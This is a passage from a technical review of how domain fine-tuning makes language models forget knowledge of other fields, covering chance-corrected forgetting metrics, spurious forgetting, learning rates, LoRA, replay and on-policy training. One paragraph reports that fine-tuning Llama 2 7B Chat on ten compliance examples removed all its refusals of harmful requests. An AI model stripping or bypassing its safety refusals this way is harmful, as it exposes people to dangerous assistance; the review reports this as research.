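Let a be the model's accuracy and x the share of questions it gets right by luck. All its wrong answers, 1 − a, are then failed guesses. Since a guess fails (k − 1)/k of the time,

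1 − a = (k − 1)/k × (x + 1 − a)

and therefore

x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

To estimate how many lucky answers will later look forgotten, Harmon and colleagues multiply the share of lucky answers before training by the share of wrong answers after it:

F_chance = (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_post)

This correction is subtracted from F, and any negative result is set to zero. The correction for backward transfer has the same value, because chance should produce gains as often as losses.

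Suppose training lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, and raw forgetting is 10 points. The share of lucky answers before training is 0.20/3, or 6.7%. Multiplying this by the error rate after training, 0.30, gives 2 points, so the corrected forgetting is 8 points. Harmon and colleagues report about 6 points for the same example, which does not follow from their formula.

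The same reasoning sets a ceiling on forgetting, since a model cannot forget what it never knew:

F_max = (k × a_pre − 1) / (k − 1)

The ceiling is 73% for the model with 80% accuracy. It is about 9% for unmodified LLaMA-7B, which scored 32.1% on the law questions and so had very little legal knowledge to lose.

Harmon and colleagues assume that a model without the answer guesses evenly among the options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. The first assumption clearly fails in the TrimLLM results. After medical specialisation, LLaMA-7B scored 12.4% on the law questions, although a model that had lost all its knowledge of law should still get about 25% by guessing evenly among four options. Lost knowledge can therefore explain at most 7 points of the 20-point fall. The rest must have another cause, such as answers in an unusable form or a consistent bias towards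 certain wrong options.

The formula also needs a stronger kind of independence than Harmon and colleagues state. A model that had to guess a question before training will often have to guess it again afterwards, but the formula treats that question as no more likely than any other to go wrong. For example, a model might know 60 of 100 four-option questions and guess the other 40, getting about 10 of them right, for a score of 70%. If it retakes the test without any training, it will get about 7.5 of those 10 wrong. The formula subtracts only 3 points, which leaves 4.5 points of "forgetting" in a model that has not changed. If the model instead repeated the same guesses, there would be no flips, and any subtraction would be too much. Testing the base model twice and counting the flips would measure this noise directly.

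### Repeated runs and unreadable answers

Questions without answer options have a similar problem, because language models usually generate text partly at random, so their answers to the same question may differ each time. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured the effect by asking three successive versions of OpenAI's GPT 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test ruled out chance. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, average accuracy on hard olympiad mathematics rose by 7.3 points. The newer version was reliably better on 17% of the questions and reliably worse on 6%.

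Xu and Wu then picked one run at random for each question and version, as if they had tested each only once. Across all comparisons, 175 answers went from right to wrong, but only 87 of these were on questions where the newer version was reliably worse. The single runs also missed 115 of the 202 reliable losses. GPT-5.5 is a newer general model, not a specialised one, so these results don't show how much harm specialisation does. But they suggest that a study with one run per question can get the average roughly right and still be wrong about which knowledge a model has lost.

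In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) reports the same problem in much smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 8B across four subjects, but in physics it got worse on more questions than it improved on. Single runs missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes they flagged were not reliable. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for fairly reliable scores.

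A model can also seem to have lost knowledge when the problem is only how it words its answers. On a test of following instructions, Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below it when the marking ignored small differences in format. Specialised models may be especially prone to this problem. Harmon and colleagues found that models adapted to programming sometimes replied to ordinary questions with computer code, so the automatic marker missed the answer. These models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when given plain chat prompts, but much of the apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples. A hospital that needs readable answers may count both badly formatted answers and lost knowledge as failures, but better prompts can fix only the formatting.

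### What a fair cross-domain test needs

Hu and colleagues warn that specialised models may be less robust on tasks that need knowledge from several domains, but every test in their table covers a single domain, so their results measure only out-of-domain loss. A test of cross-domain loss should give the base model and the specialised model the same cross-domain questions and compare their answers to each one. Without the base model, the test would have the same flaw as the source drop, because a question that joins two fields is likely to be harder for any model. The same caution applies to *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which varies the number of domains in a task from one to four.

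The test also has to score each domain separately. For the question about sharing a patient's head scan, one added question could ask whether such a scan can reveal a face, and another whether the law treats recognisable data as personal. Suppose a base model gets both of these parts right for 64 of 100 cross-domain questions, and answers the full question correctly for 60 of those 64. After medical training, it gets both parts right for only 54, because it has forgotten some law. If it still answers the full question correctly for 51 of the 54, its ability to combine the fields is intact, and the forgotten law explains the drop in correct answers. If it does so for only 36, it has also become worse at combining what it knows.

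Finally, the questions must require knowledge from both domains. To build MMLU-CD, Wang and colleagues drew pairs of questions from different subject groups in MMLU, such as the humanities and the social sciences. They used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to judge whether each pair could be merged, extract the core knowledge from both and write a new multiple-choice question. People then checked a sample and removed questions that were incoherent, wrongly marked or solvable with knowledge from only one domain. Since they checked only a sample, some single-domain questions may remain.

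The answer options can give too much away, even in a well-written question. If legal knowledge rules out two of the four, a lawyer who knows no medicine can guess correctly half the time. A more direct check would give the questions to doctors without legal training and lawyers without medical training, and keep only those on which neither group does better than guessing. If the lawyers scored 70%, a medical model's failure on the same questions could come from a loss of legal knowledge alone.

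## How much fine-tuning takes from other domains

A full-size model trained for one domain usually loses some knowledge of others, but the amount varies widely. Harmon and colleagues compared each of almost 30 trained models with the model it started from, using 12 public benchmarks that cover close to 100 subjects. They counted changes question by question and corrected for lucky guesses.

### Models for programming and mathematics

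The tests of continued pretraining used Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba made by training its general Qwen2.5 models further on very large amounts of code and mathematics. Other tests used models fine-tuned on large sets of written-out reasoning, such as OpenMath2 and Nemotron Code Reasoning. In the table, "known before" is the estimated percentage of questions that the starting model answered correctly, excluding lucky guesses, and the last column is the percentage of those answers that were forgotten.

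| Model | Right to wrong (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Known before (%) | Share of known answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 6.8 | 5.1 | 50.9 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 | 60.4 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 8.0 | 4.2 | 71.8 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.4 | 5.1 | 74.6 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 | 60.4 | 21% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 | 62.1 | 14% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 | 62.4 | 28% |
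| Nemotron Code Reasoning 14B | 14.9 | 5.8 | 72.1 | 21% |
| OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 | 54.5 | 53% |

The coding models got wrong about a tenth of the questions their base models had answered correctly. Harmon and colleagues conclude that larger models forget slightly less. This is true of the share of previously correct answers that were lost, which fell from 13% to 9% as model size increased, but the raw percentage lost rose up to 14 billion parameters before it dropped. Average accuracy fell by only about one to four points, because gains on other questions offset much of the loss.

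Training on mathematics did more harm than training on code. On the benchmarks' liberal arts questions, which include law, history and psychology, Qwen2.5-Math 7B lost 20.0% and gained 1.6%, while the coding model of the same size lost 7.0% and gained 2.2%. On science and technology questions, which include medicine, the mathematics model lost 14.4% and the coding model lost 5.9%.

INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, seems to have changed very little in its further training, yet 1.3% of its answers went from right to wrong and 1.4% went the other way. Apparent forgetting of about one percentage point is therefore probably noise, and the noise may be greater in weaker models, which guess more often. Forgetting on the scale of the coding models is also not unique to specialisation. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a general assistant, caused 8.2% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers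 to go from right to wrong, slightly more than the 7.6% for the coding model, though it also brought larger gains, of 11.0%.

Models fine-tuned on narrow reasoning data lost the most. OpenMath2 lost more than half of the answers its starting model got right. OpenThinker3, whose training data mixed several domains, lost 14% and gained more correct answers than it lost. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the broader mixture helped, but the models also differ in their starting models and training data, and no single factor explained all the results.

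Some of the loss probably comes from how the models format their answers rather than from lost knowledge. On the benchmarks' mathematics questions, OpenMath2 lost 17.1% and gained 6.9%, and Qwen2.5-Math 7B lost 7.5% and gained 4.3%. Training on mathematics data is unlikely to have removed either model's knowledge of mathematics. The tests required the letter of an option, but when Harmon and colleagues read individual answers from the code-reasoning models, some gave a number instead and others buried the answer in Python code.

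### Small specialists with small losses

Kumaresan measured how well specialised models predict text, using a loss for which lower is better. The base model was Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters, taken only 7% of the way through its pretraining. Kumaresan trained one copy on Python code, one on science questions with supporting text and one on fiction, for 2,000 steps each, then tested every copy on all three domains.

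| Model | Loss on code | Loss on science | Loss on fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.087 | 2.892 | 2.974 |
| Code specialist | 1.879 | 2.909 | 2.977 |
| Science specialist | 2.174 | 2.557 | 3.061 |
| Fiction specialist | 2.102 | 2.890 | 2.219 |

Kumaresan overstates this by calling it catastrophic forgetting outside each specialist's domain. The science specialist did worst, with a loss about 4% higher on code and 3% higher on fiction. This means the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 8% on average in both domains, while on science text it rose by about 40%. The code specialist was slightly worse on science and almost unchanged on fiction. The fiction specialist was slightly worse on code and no worse on science.

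These results come from a single training run, and loss is an indirect measure of knowledge. A small rise in average loss could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere or a few facts lost completely. The results still show that a specialist model can improve a great deal in its own domain while its predictions in other domains get only a little worse.

### A collapse within one field

Much larger losses appear in customer-support software. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) fine-tuned the general model Qwen3-8B separately on four tasks: identifying what a customer wants, answering questions from help articles, summarising conversations, and replying as a chatbot that must decide whether to call a software tool. They scored the last three tasks from 0 to 100 by how much the wording of each answer overlapped with a reference answer.

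Fine-tuning raised the chatbot specialist's score on its own task from 29.4 to 42.3. Compared with the base model, its score fell from 49.0 to 18.1 on question answering and from 38.2 to 14.4 on summarisation, a loss of more than 60% on both.

The model did lose ability, but hardly any knowledge of another domain. Neither task required it to remember much, because the question-answering prompt contained the relevant articles and the summarisation prompt contained the conversation. But each task required a structured record with different fields, such as an answer with its evidence for question answering, or a decision with a reply for the chatbot. After 15,000 chatbot examples, the specialist may have kept writing chatbot records when the prompt required something else.

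A second set of tasks, based on real business calls, gave similar results. One specialist, fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-9B to write lists of follow-up actions, scored 57.1 on meeting summaries, above the base model's 52.4. Another, fine-tuned to write meeting summaries, scored 48.3 on action lists, close to the base model's 49.2. Both tasks require a short piece of writing. A specialist trained to classify the outcome of a call using one of 30 labels scored below 5 on both. Laskar and colleagues conclude that skills transfer better between tasks with similar outputs.

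Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can harm even the task it is meant to improve. The question-answering specialist made from Qwen3-8B scored 39.6 on question answering, more than nine points below its base model. It had only 200 simulated training examples, whereas experts wrote the test questions.

Losses can also build up when developers train one model on several tasks in turn. Laskar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to identify customers' intents, then trained it on three other tasks. Its final accuracy on intents was 25.9%, compared with 89.7% for the base model. When they reversed the order, so that intents came last, accuracy was 98.9%.

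### Why the results differ

Model size may be one reason that fine-tuning on one domain makes a model forget others. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from estimates that a language model can store about two to four bits of information per parameter. A small model trained on enough text approaches that limit, and must then overwrite old information to learn more.

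They tested this by training tiny models, with six million parameters, on English text and then on Spanish. A model that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. One that had seen 20 tokens per parameter could improve without getting worse at English, provided that the Spanish training also penalised changes to its earlier predictions. When Marek and colleagues compared models of different sizes that had started with the same loss, the larger ones forgot less.

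This fits the results for the coding models, where larger models lost a smaller share of their answers. It may also explain why Kumaresan's specialists lost so little, since their base model was far from fully pretrained and probably had spare capacity. The models most at risk would be small ones with very long pretraining. These are also the models a clinic is most likely to run on its own computer. Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter.

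However, model size cannot explain most of the disagreement. The largest losses here occurred in models with eight or nine billion parameters, and the smallest in one with 410 million. Luo and colleagues also found that larger models lost more, partly because they performed better before fine-tuning.

The range of the training data seems to matter more. The cleanest comparison comes from Laskar and colleagues, who also trained Qwen3-8B on all four public tasks together. That version scored 39.8 on question answering, 52.6 on summarisation and 42.1 as a chatbot. It matched the chatbot specialist on the chatbot task without collapsing on the other two. The model evidently had enough capacity for all these skills, and the specialist lost two of them because nothing in its training required them. The comparison is weaker evidence about skills that the mixed training left out.

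How much a model loses in other domains also depends on whether training teaches it a field or a task format. A large body of programming text includes many kinds of writing, such as explanations and discussions. But a model trained on thousands of examples with the same layout learns to use that layout, and may do so even when a question calls for a different one.

A general model with several billion parameters seems to lose about a tenth to a fifth of its correct answers in other domains after broad training in one domain. After narrow training, it can lose a quarter to a half, though an unknown part of that loss is due to format. These estimates come from models for code and mathematics, and may not hold for a medical model's knowledge of law.

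### Whether the knowledge is erased or hidden

Fine-tuned models can still give some of the answers that tests count as forgotten, since the coding models recovered many of theirs once the prompt included worked examples. Harmon and colleagues cite Kotha and colleagues (2024) for a possible explanation, called implicit task inference. A language model has to infer from the prompt what kind of task it has been given, and fine-tuning can skew that inference towards the tasks in the training data while leaving the model's other abilities intact. A medical model might treat a question about a hospital contract as a request for clinical advice, even though it could still answer the legal question. Palit and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that a different prompt can restore a lost ability.

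Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested the idea with invented facts, so they could know what the model had learned and when. They first trained a model on details such as the birthdays and universities of 100,000 fictional people. They then taught it to answer questions about the same people, and finally trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

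To find out what remained, Zheng and colleagues saved copies of the model at many points during training. They retrained each copy once on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. This could not have restored lost facts, because the retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions. The copy from step 150 scored close to 100%, and the copy from the end of training on the new people scored 96%. They call this spurious forgetting. In their account, the model had kept almost all the facts but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply them to the questions.

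Fine-tuning can restore a behaviour as quickly as it removes it. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that taught it to obey every request, and it went from refusing all the harmful requests in a safety test to refusing none. Fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals then raised the refusal rate to about 99%. Refusing a request is more a habit than a piece of knowledge, so this result is weaker evidence about whether a medical model still knows the law.

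### How training can hide a fact

Palit and colleagues found that a shift shared across old facts, which hides them, differs from gradual damage to each fact. This difference suggests how so much knowledge can become inaccessible so quickly.

Suppose a model names a person's home town by picking the city with the highest score. It gives Boston, the correct answer, a score of 5, Lisbon 3 and Denver 2. Training on new people who all come from European cities then adds 4 to the score of every European city. Lisbon now has 7, so the model answers incorrectly, but it still ranks Boston above Denver, and subtracting the 4 points would restore the right answer. If further training also cuts Boston's score to 1, subtracting the 4 points no longer fixes the error, because Lisbon would still have 3.

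In their simplified model of memory, each fact has a key by which the network looks it up:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is a direction that all the keys share, e is specific to one fact, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. To a first approximation, training on the new facts moves the internal representation of every old fact at the rate

−α × δ

where δ is the average error signal from the new facts. If the new answers all lie in one region, as the European cities do, the errors agree and the whole memory shifts. If the new answers are spread over all regions, the errors largely cancel out and only the slow wear remains. A larger α makes the shift faster. The model learns the details of each new fact more slowly, because a single fact supplies only a small part of the training signal.

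Palit and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a real language model, OLMo 2 1B. They recorded which facts it answered correctly, then fine-tuned it on new ones. In one run, the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. Recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. In another run, the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers, and recall of the old facts did not recover on its own.

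They argue that a product's name hints at its maker, as a car's name hints at a car company, so the shared shift stays useful for the new facts and training never reverses it. Most of the old facts were still in the model, however. When Palit and colleagues removed the single strongest direction of change from each weight matrix, recall largely returned in both runs. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The repair also made the model forget some of the new facts, but it remembered more old facts than an unrepaired model with the same accuracy on the new ones.

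Medical facts are probably more like the facts about products than those about invented people, because a drug's name often indicates its class and symptoms indicate a disease. If so, a medical model's hidden knowledge of other fields may stay hidden however long medical training continues. This is a guess based on one small model, and Palit and colleagues note that their two sets of facts also differed in other ways.

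### Inside a medical model

To study what medical training had changed inside a model, Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared the general model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a medically fine-tuned version, on two tests of medical terms. In the first, the models had to choose the correct definition from five options. The general model scored 76.1% and the medical model 74.1%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In the second, they had to decide whether a word in a patient's notes was medical jargon. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%, when guessing would give 50%.

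On the second test, the medical model was wrong on 368 questions that the general model got right. In 367 of them, it had labelled an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon. It was also overconfident on both tests.

To trace the cause, Keng and Sun split each model's output into contributions from its components, the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that make up its layers. The score for each possible answer is the sum

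w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

where c is a component's contribution and w is its weight, normally 1. The same four components were the most accurate at choosing definitions in both models, and the wider rankings were similar too. Medical training had mostly changed how strongly existing components influenced the answer.

Keng and Sun then adjusted only the weights w, without retraining the components. The medical model's score on the jargon test rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, mainly because the adjustment reduced the weights of two components that favoured the jargon label to nearly zero. The same procedure lowered the general model's score by one percentage point, so the gain came from correcting a bias specific to the medical model.

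This study concerns medical terms, so it does not measure losses in other fields. It also covers only one pair of models, whose training differed in more than domain, and it traces only the direct effect of each component on the answer. But it supports the idea that fine-tuning can make a model worse by changing how it uses knowledge it still has.

### Recovering what remains

If fine-tuning has only hidden a model's legal knowledge, a hospital may be able to recover it with worked examples in the prompt or a short round of retraining. If the knowledge is gone, the hospital has to teach it to the model again, supply the relevant law in the prompt, or use another model.

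The hospital could separate the two cases with a test like that of Zheng and colleagues. It would briefly retrain a copy of the medical model on some legal questions, then test it on others that require different facts. A score close to the base model's would mean that most of the knowledge had survived. The repair may need little data, as with the ten refusals, but it can also need a lot, as with the fictional people, where the retraining used half of the original questions.

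A fact that fine-tuning has hidden is as useless as one it has erased until someone makes it accessible again. A doctor who asks a medical model whether the hospital may share a head scan has no reason to add legal examples to the prompt, and may not notice that the legal part of the answer is wrong.

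## Whether better training prevents the loss

If the training method causes forgetting, a better method should give a model the same skill in its own domain while leaving its other abilities intact. Researchers have tried many methods, from making smaller updates to the model to training it on its own answers. The best prevent most of the measured loss on some tasks but not all, and law has been one of the harder cases.

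### Smaller training steps

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned models with one to eight billion parameters on their two tasks, clinical calculation (the MedCalc benchmark) and product search. They compared learning rates of 0.000001, 0.000005 and 0.00002, and for each rate kept the version that did best on the trained task. They usually measured general ability as the average score on following instructions, school mathematics and programming. The table gives their MedCalc results at the two lower rates, averaged over Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. TALR is their own training method, explained below.

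| Training | Learning rate | MedCalc (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 0.000001 | 53.4 | 69.2 |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.000005 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| TALR | 0.000001 | 50.1 | 71.7 |
| TALR | 0.000005 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

With ordinary SFT, the smaller learning rate lowered the MedCalc score by 2.4 points but preserved 31 points of general ability. The effect on MedCalc varied by model, with Qwen2.5-3B scoring about five points lower and Gemma3-4B slightly higher.

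A small learning rate does not prevent every loss, and one that is too small can keep a model from learning the domain. When Lin and colleagues trained a programming model on 395,000 mathematics problems, a rate of 0.000005 gave the best balance, and the model learned less mathematics at a rate ten times smaller. Training also takes longer at small rates. At the smallest rate, Gemma3-4B reached its best MedCalc score only around the twelfth pass through the data.

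Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. They measured general ability with nine kinds of test, including programming, general knowledge and refusing harmful requests. When they trained the model to use software tools, they compared combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used in each training step). One combination scored about one point lower than another on tool use but preserved 9.3 points more general ability.

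Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved during training and how well the model fitted the new data, but neither measure distinguished the settings that harmed the model's other abilities from the safe ones. Developers therefore have to test those abilities as they tune the model. Three of the nine kinds of test were enough to pick the same settings as all nine, but a hospital that needs its model to handle legal questions would need to include them in the tests.

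Both studies found that scores fell less on multiple-choice tests than on tasks that require longer answers, such as writing a program. The multiple-choice tests included MMLU, which covers many subjects, including law and medicine. Much of the benefit of a small learning rate may therefore come from preserving the model's ability to produce a usable answer, rather than its knowledge of other fields.

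### Why smaller steps should do less harm

The ceiling on forgetting that Lin and colleagues derive, k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ, rests on a simplified picture of training. In this picture, each step moves the model's probability for a token, q, part of the way towards its probability in the domain text, p:

new q ∝ q^(1 − λ) × p^λ

If λ is 0, nothing changes, and if λ is 1, the model moves all the way to p. Suppose the right token has a probability of 1% under the model and 99% in the domain text. A step with λ = 0.5 raises the model's probability to 50%, while λ = 0.1 raises it only to about 2.5%.

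The possible harm from each step has one part proportional to λ and another proportional to λ². If λ is halved, learning the same amount takes about twice as many steps. Over all the steps, the first part then adds up to the same total (2 × ½ = 1), while the second adds up to half as much (2 × ¼ = ½). Smaller steps therefore lower the ceiling on harm but don't bring it to zero.

The constants k₁ and k₂ depend mostly on "hard" tokens, which are tokens the model gives a low probability. The pull on a token is log(p/q). This is 4.6 for a token at 1% and 0.1 for a token at 90%, so the pull on the hard token is more than 40 times as strong.

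Lin and colleagues present their formula as an approximation. Real training changes weights that the model's predictions share, rather than adjusting each probability separately. They also assume that training can correct the hard tokens while only slightly changing the model's other predictions. Someone who thinks specialisation makes models brittle would dispute that assumption.

### Giving hard tokens less weight

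Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR) follows from this argument. Ordinary SFT counts every token of the desired answer equally, so a few hard tokens can dominate a step. TALR multiplies each token's loss by a weight

w = p^(1/τ)

where p is now the probability that the model currently gives to the correct token, and τ sets how sharply the weight falls for hard tokens. With τ = 0.5, a token at 90% gets a weight of 0.81 and a token at 20% gets 0.04. No weight may fall below 0.01, so the model never ignores a token completely. TALR recalculates the weights at every step, so a hard token counts for more as the model starts to learn it.

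However, hard tokens often carry the new knowledge. In one MedCalc example, the model gave a low probability to the conversion factor for a drug dose, the kind of fact medical training should teach. The choice of τ therefore matters a great deal. Lin and colleagues set it from the typical loss in each batch. When they fixed it at 1 instead, Qwen3-4B never got above 21.7% on MedCalc, compared with 58.3% for the adaptive version at the same learning rate.

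At the higher rate, TALR preserved 12 points of general ability and lost less than two points on MedCalc. At the lower rate, it gained 2.4 points of general ability but lost 3.3 on MedCalc, so it offered little if any improvement. Ordinary SFT at the lower rate came within a point of TALR's MedCalc score at the higher rate, with 19 points more general ability. The learning rate mattered more than the weighting, and TALR is mainly useful to a developer who needs the last few points of domain performance.

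*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) also supports the focus on hard tokens. It reports that leaving these tokens out of training reduces the damage to other tasks. Training on answers written by a language model, which contain fewer hard tokens, had a similar effect.

### Whether LoRA forgets less

LoRA confines training to a small low-rank update, so one might expect it to disturb less of what the model knows. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, using the learning rate at which the model learned most under each method.

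In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) reproduced that result and then varied the learning rate for both methods. For any model trained with LoRA, they could find a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. This held for GPT-2 and for Llama 2 7B trained on mathematics, as long as full fine-tuning used the same optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) as the original pretraining. A lower learning rate can also make full fine-tuning learn less and forget less.

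*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports a similar result. In its experiment with medical exam questions, a small Qwen model learned 191 answers and forgot 264 with full fine-tuning, and learned 193 and forgot 286 with LoRA.

LoRA did much worse than full fine-tuning in Lin and colleagues' experiments, averaging 18.1% on MedCalc at the lower learning rate, but the comparison was probably unfair because they used the same learning rates for both methods. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found that LoRA's best rate was ten times higher, although it tested a small model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. The LoRA version of Gemma3-4B also had the same general score, 12.41%, at both learning rates, even though its MedCalc scores differed by 16 points, which looks more like a fault in the test than forgetting.

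LoRA still compares well with other methods that train only a small number of parameters. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six of them and found that LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine of 12 settings. LoRA's clearest advantage is that a hospital could switch off a medical adapter for a question about a contract. Switching it off does not help with a question about sharing a head scan, for which the hospital would want both the medical training and the base model's legal knowledge.

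### Mixing general text back in

A developer can also add general text to the domain data, a method known as replay. Training then penalises any change that makes the model worse at general text.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much general text is needed. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 domains, and found that a single formula predicted the loss on general text afterwards with an average error of about 0.5%:

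L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of tokens of domain text, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of general text in the mix. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each domain. For legal text, β is 0.36 and α is 0.78. Ten times as much legal text therefore multiplies the middle term by 2.3, and a model ten times larger divides it by 6.

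Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% of general text is enough to prevent forgetting. Their constants suggest that whether 1% is enough depends on the domain. With p = 0.01, the middle term shrinks by about 96% for mathematics, but by only 70% for biomedical articles and 63% for legal text. A share of 5% would cut the term for legal text by 87%. The difference matters most for small models, since the formula predicts that legal text does little harm to the largest model even without replay. Replay does not reduce the constant E, about 0.06, which Bethune and colleagues attribute to restarting training at a higher learning rate than the one at which pretraining ended.

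These models are small, and the formula predicts their loss on text, not their scores on tasks. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how replay affects task scores. Three models that learned several tasks in turn dropped between 11 and 17 points on the earlier ones. Replaying 1% of the old data reduced the drop to three to five points. When the replayed answers came from the model itself, the remaining drop shrank by a further 42 to 46%.

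### Training on the model's own answers

On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it has just produced. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared it with SFT on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B with different settings to compare models with equal skill at the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on other tests almost unchanged, whereas SFT lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

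Their explanation is that a question usually has many acceptable answers, and reinforcement learning favours those the model already tends to give. Suppose a model gives three correct wordings probabilities of 30%, 10% and 1%, and wrong answers the remaining 59%. If reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer, ideally it removes the wrong answers and scales up the correct ones in proportion, to about 73%, 24% and 2%. SFT on a textbook that always uses the third wording pushes that wording from 1% towards 100%. Both models then answer correctly, but SFT has changed the model far more.

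The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this change:

KL = sum of new × ln(new / old)

The KL divergence from the original model is 0.9 for the reinforced model and 4.6 for the model trained on the textbook. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among all models that always answer correctly, the one that scales up the probabilities of the original model's correct answers has the smallest divergence from it. They also found that divergence on the new task predicted forgetting on other tasks, accounting for 71% of the variation among their language models and 96% in a small image-recognition network. The proof and the experiments don't quite match, because the proof uses a version of KL that weights the change by the new probabilities, while the version that predicted forgetting best uses the old ones. Both versions predicted well in the small network.

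Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in making wrong answers less likely. To find out which difference mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded the model's correct answers and ignored its wrong ones. This caused as little forgetting as ordinary reinforcement learning. A method that penalised wrong answers but took all its examples from outside the model behaved like SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the benefit to the model's own answers, and suggests that collecting them once per pass through the data may be enough. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* found that training on a model's own answers was also what allowed gains in mathematics to carry over to other domains, with either reinforcement or supervised learning.

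*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a related reason for SFT's losses. In a simple linear model, imitating the style of examples can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers, even when all the examples are correct.

Joshi and colleagues dispute that SFT has to cause more forgetting. They compared it with self-distillation, an on-policy method that needs only the example answers. The model attempts a question, and a second copy that has seen the example answer guides each token of the attempt. The table shows the results when they chose settings based on both how much the model improved on the trained task and how much general ability it kept.

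| Trained task | Method | Gain on the task (points) | General ability lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Ordinary SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry | Self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | Ordinary SFT | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Tool use | Self-distillation | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | Ordinary SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| US bar exam | Self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT and self-distillation performed about equally well on chemistry and tool use, but self-distillation was clearly better on law. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most three points, SFT raised the bar-exam score by up to 7.3 points and self-distillation by up to 18.5. They also repeated an experiment from *Retaining by Doing* and found SFT settings that matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

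Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many SFT settings, so one badly chosen learning rate does not fully explain their disagreement with Joshi and colleagues. The models differed in size, and the two groups may have searched different ranges. Self-distillation tolerated a wider range of learning rates than SFT, which makes it safer for a developer who cannot test many. But in the bar-exam results, neither method got its full gain in law without a noticeable loss elsewhere, which suggests that forgetting is not only a matter of tuning.

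On-policy reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model sometimes gives. A model that has never learned a rule of privacy law will rarely state it by chance, so developers have to teach it the rule another way.

### Updating only selected experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, different domains tend to use different experts, so a developer can try to confine each domain's training to the experts it uses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dynamic Expert Specialization* with a method called DES-MoE. They used it to train DeepSeek-V2-Lite on six domains together, including mathematics, programming and legal judgments.

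DES-MoE first counts how often the router picks each expert for text from each domain. An expert belongs to a domain if the router picks it at least 60% as often as that domain's busiest expert. For example, if the busiest legal expert handles half of the legal tokens, every expert that handles at least 30% of them counts as legal. If an expert belongs to two domains, DES-MoE copies it so that each domain has its own version.

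Training has three phases. For roughly the first 20% of the steps, the router and the layers that all domains share can change. For the next 50%, only the router and the current domain's experts can change, and for the last 30%, only those experts can. A penalty that fades during training also keeps the router close to its original routing.

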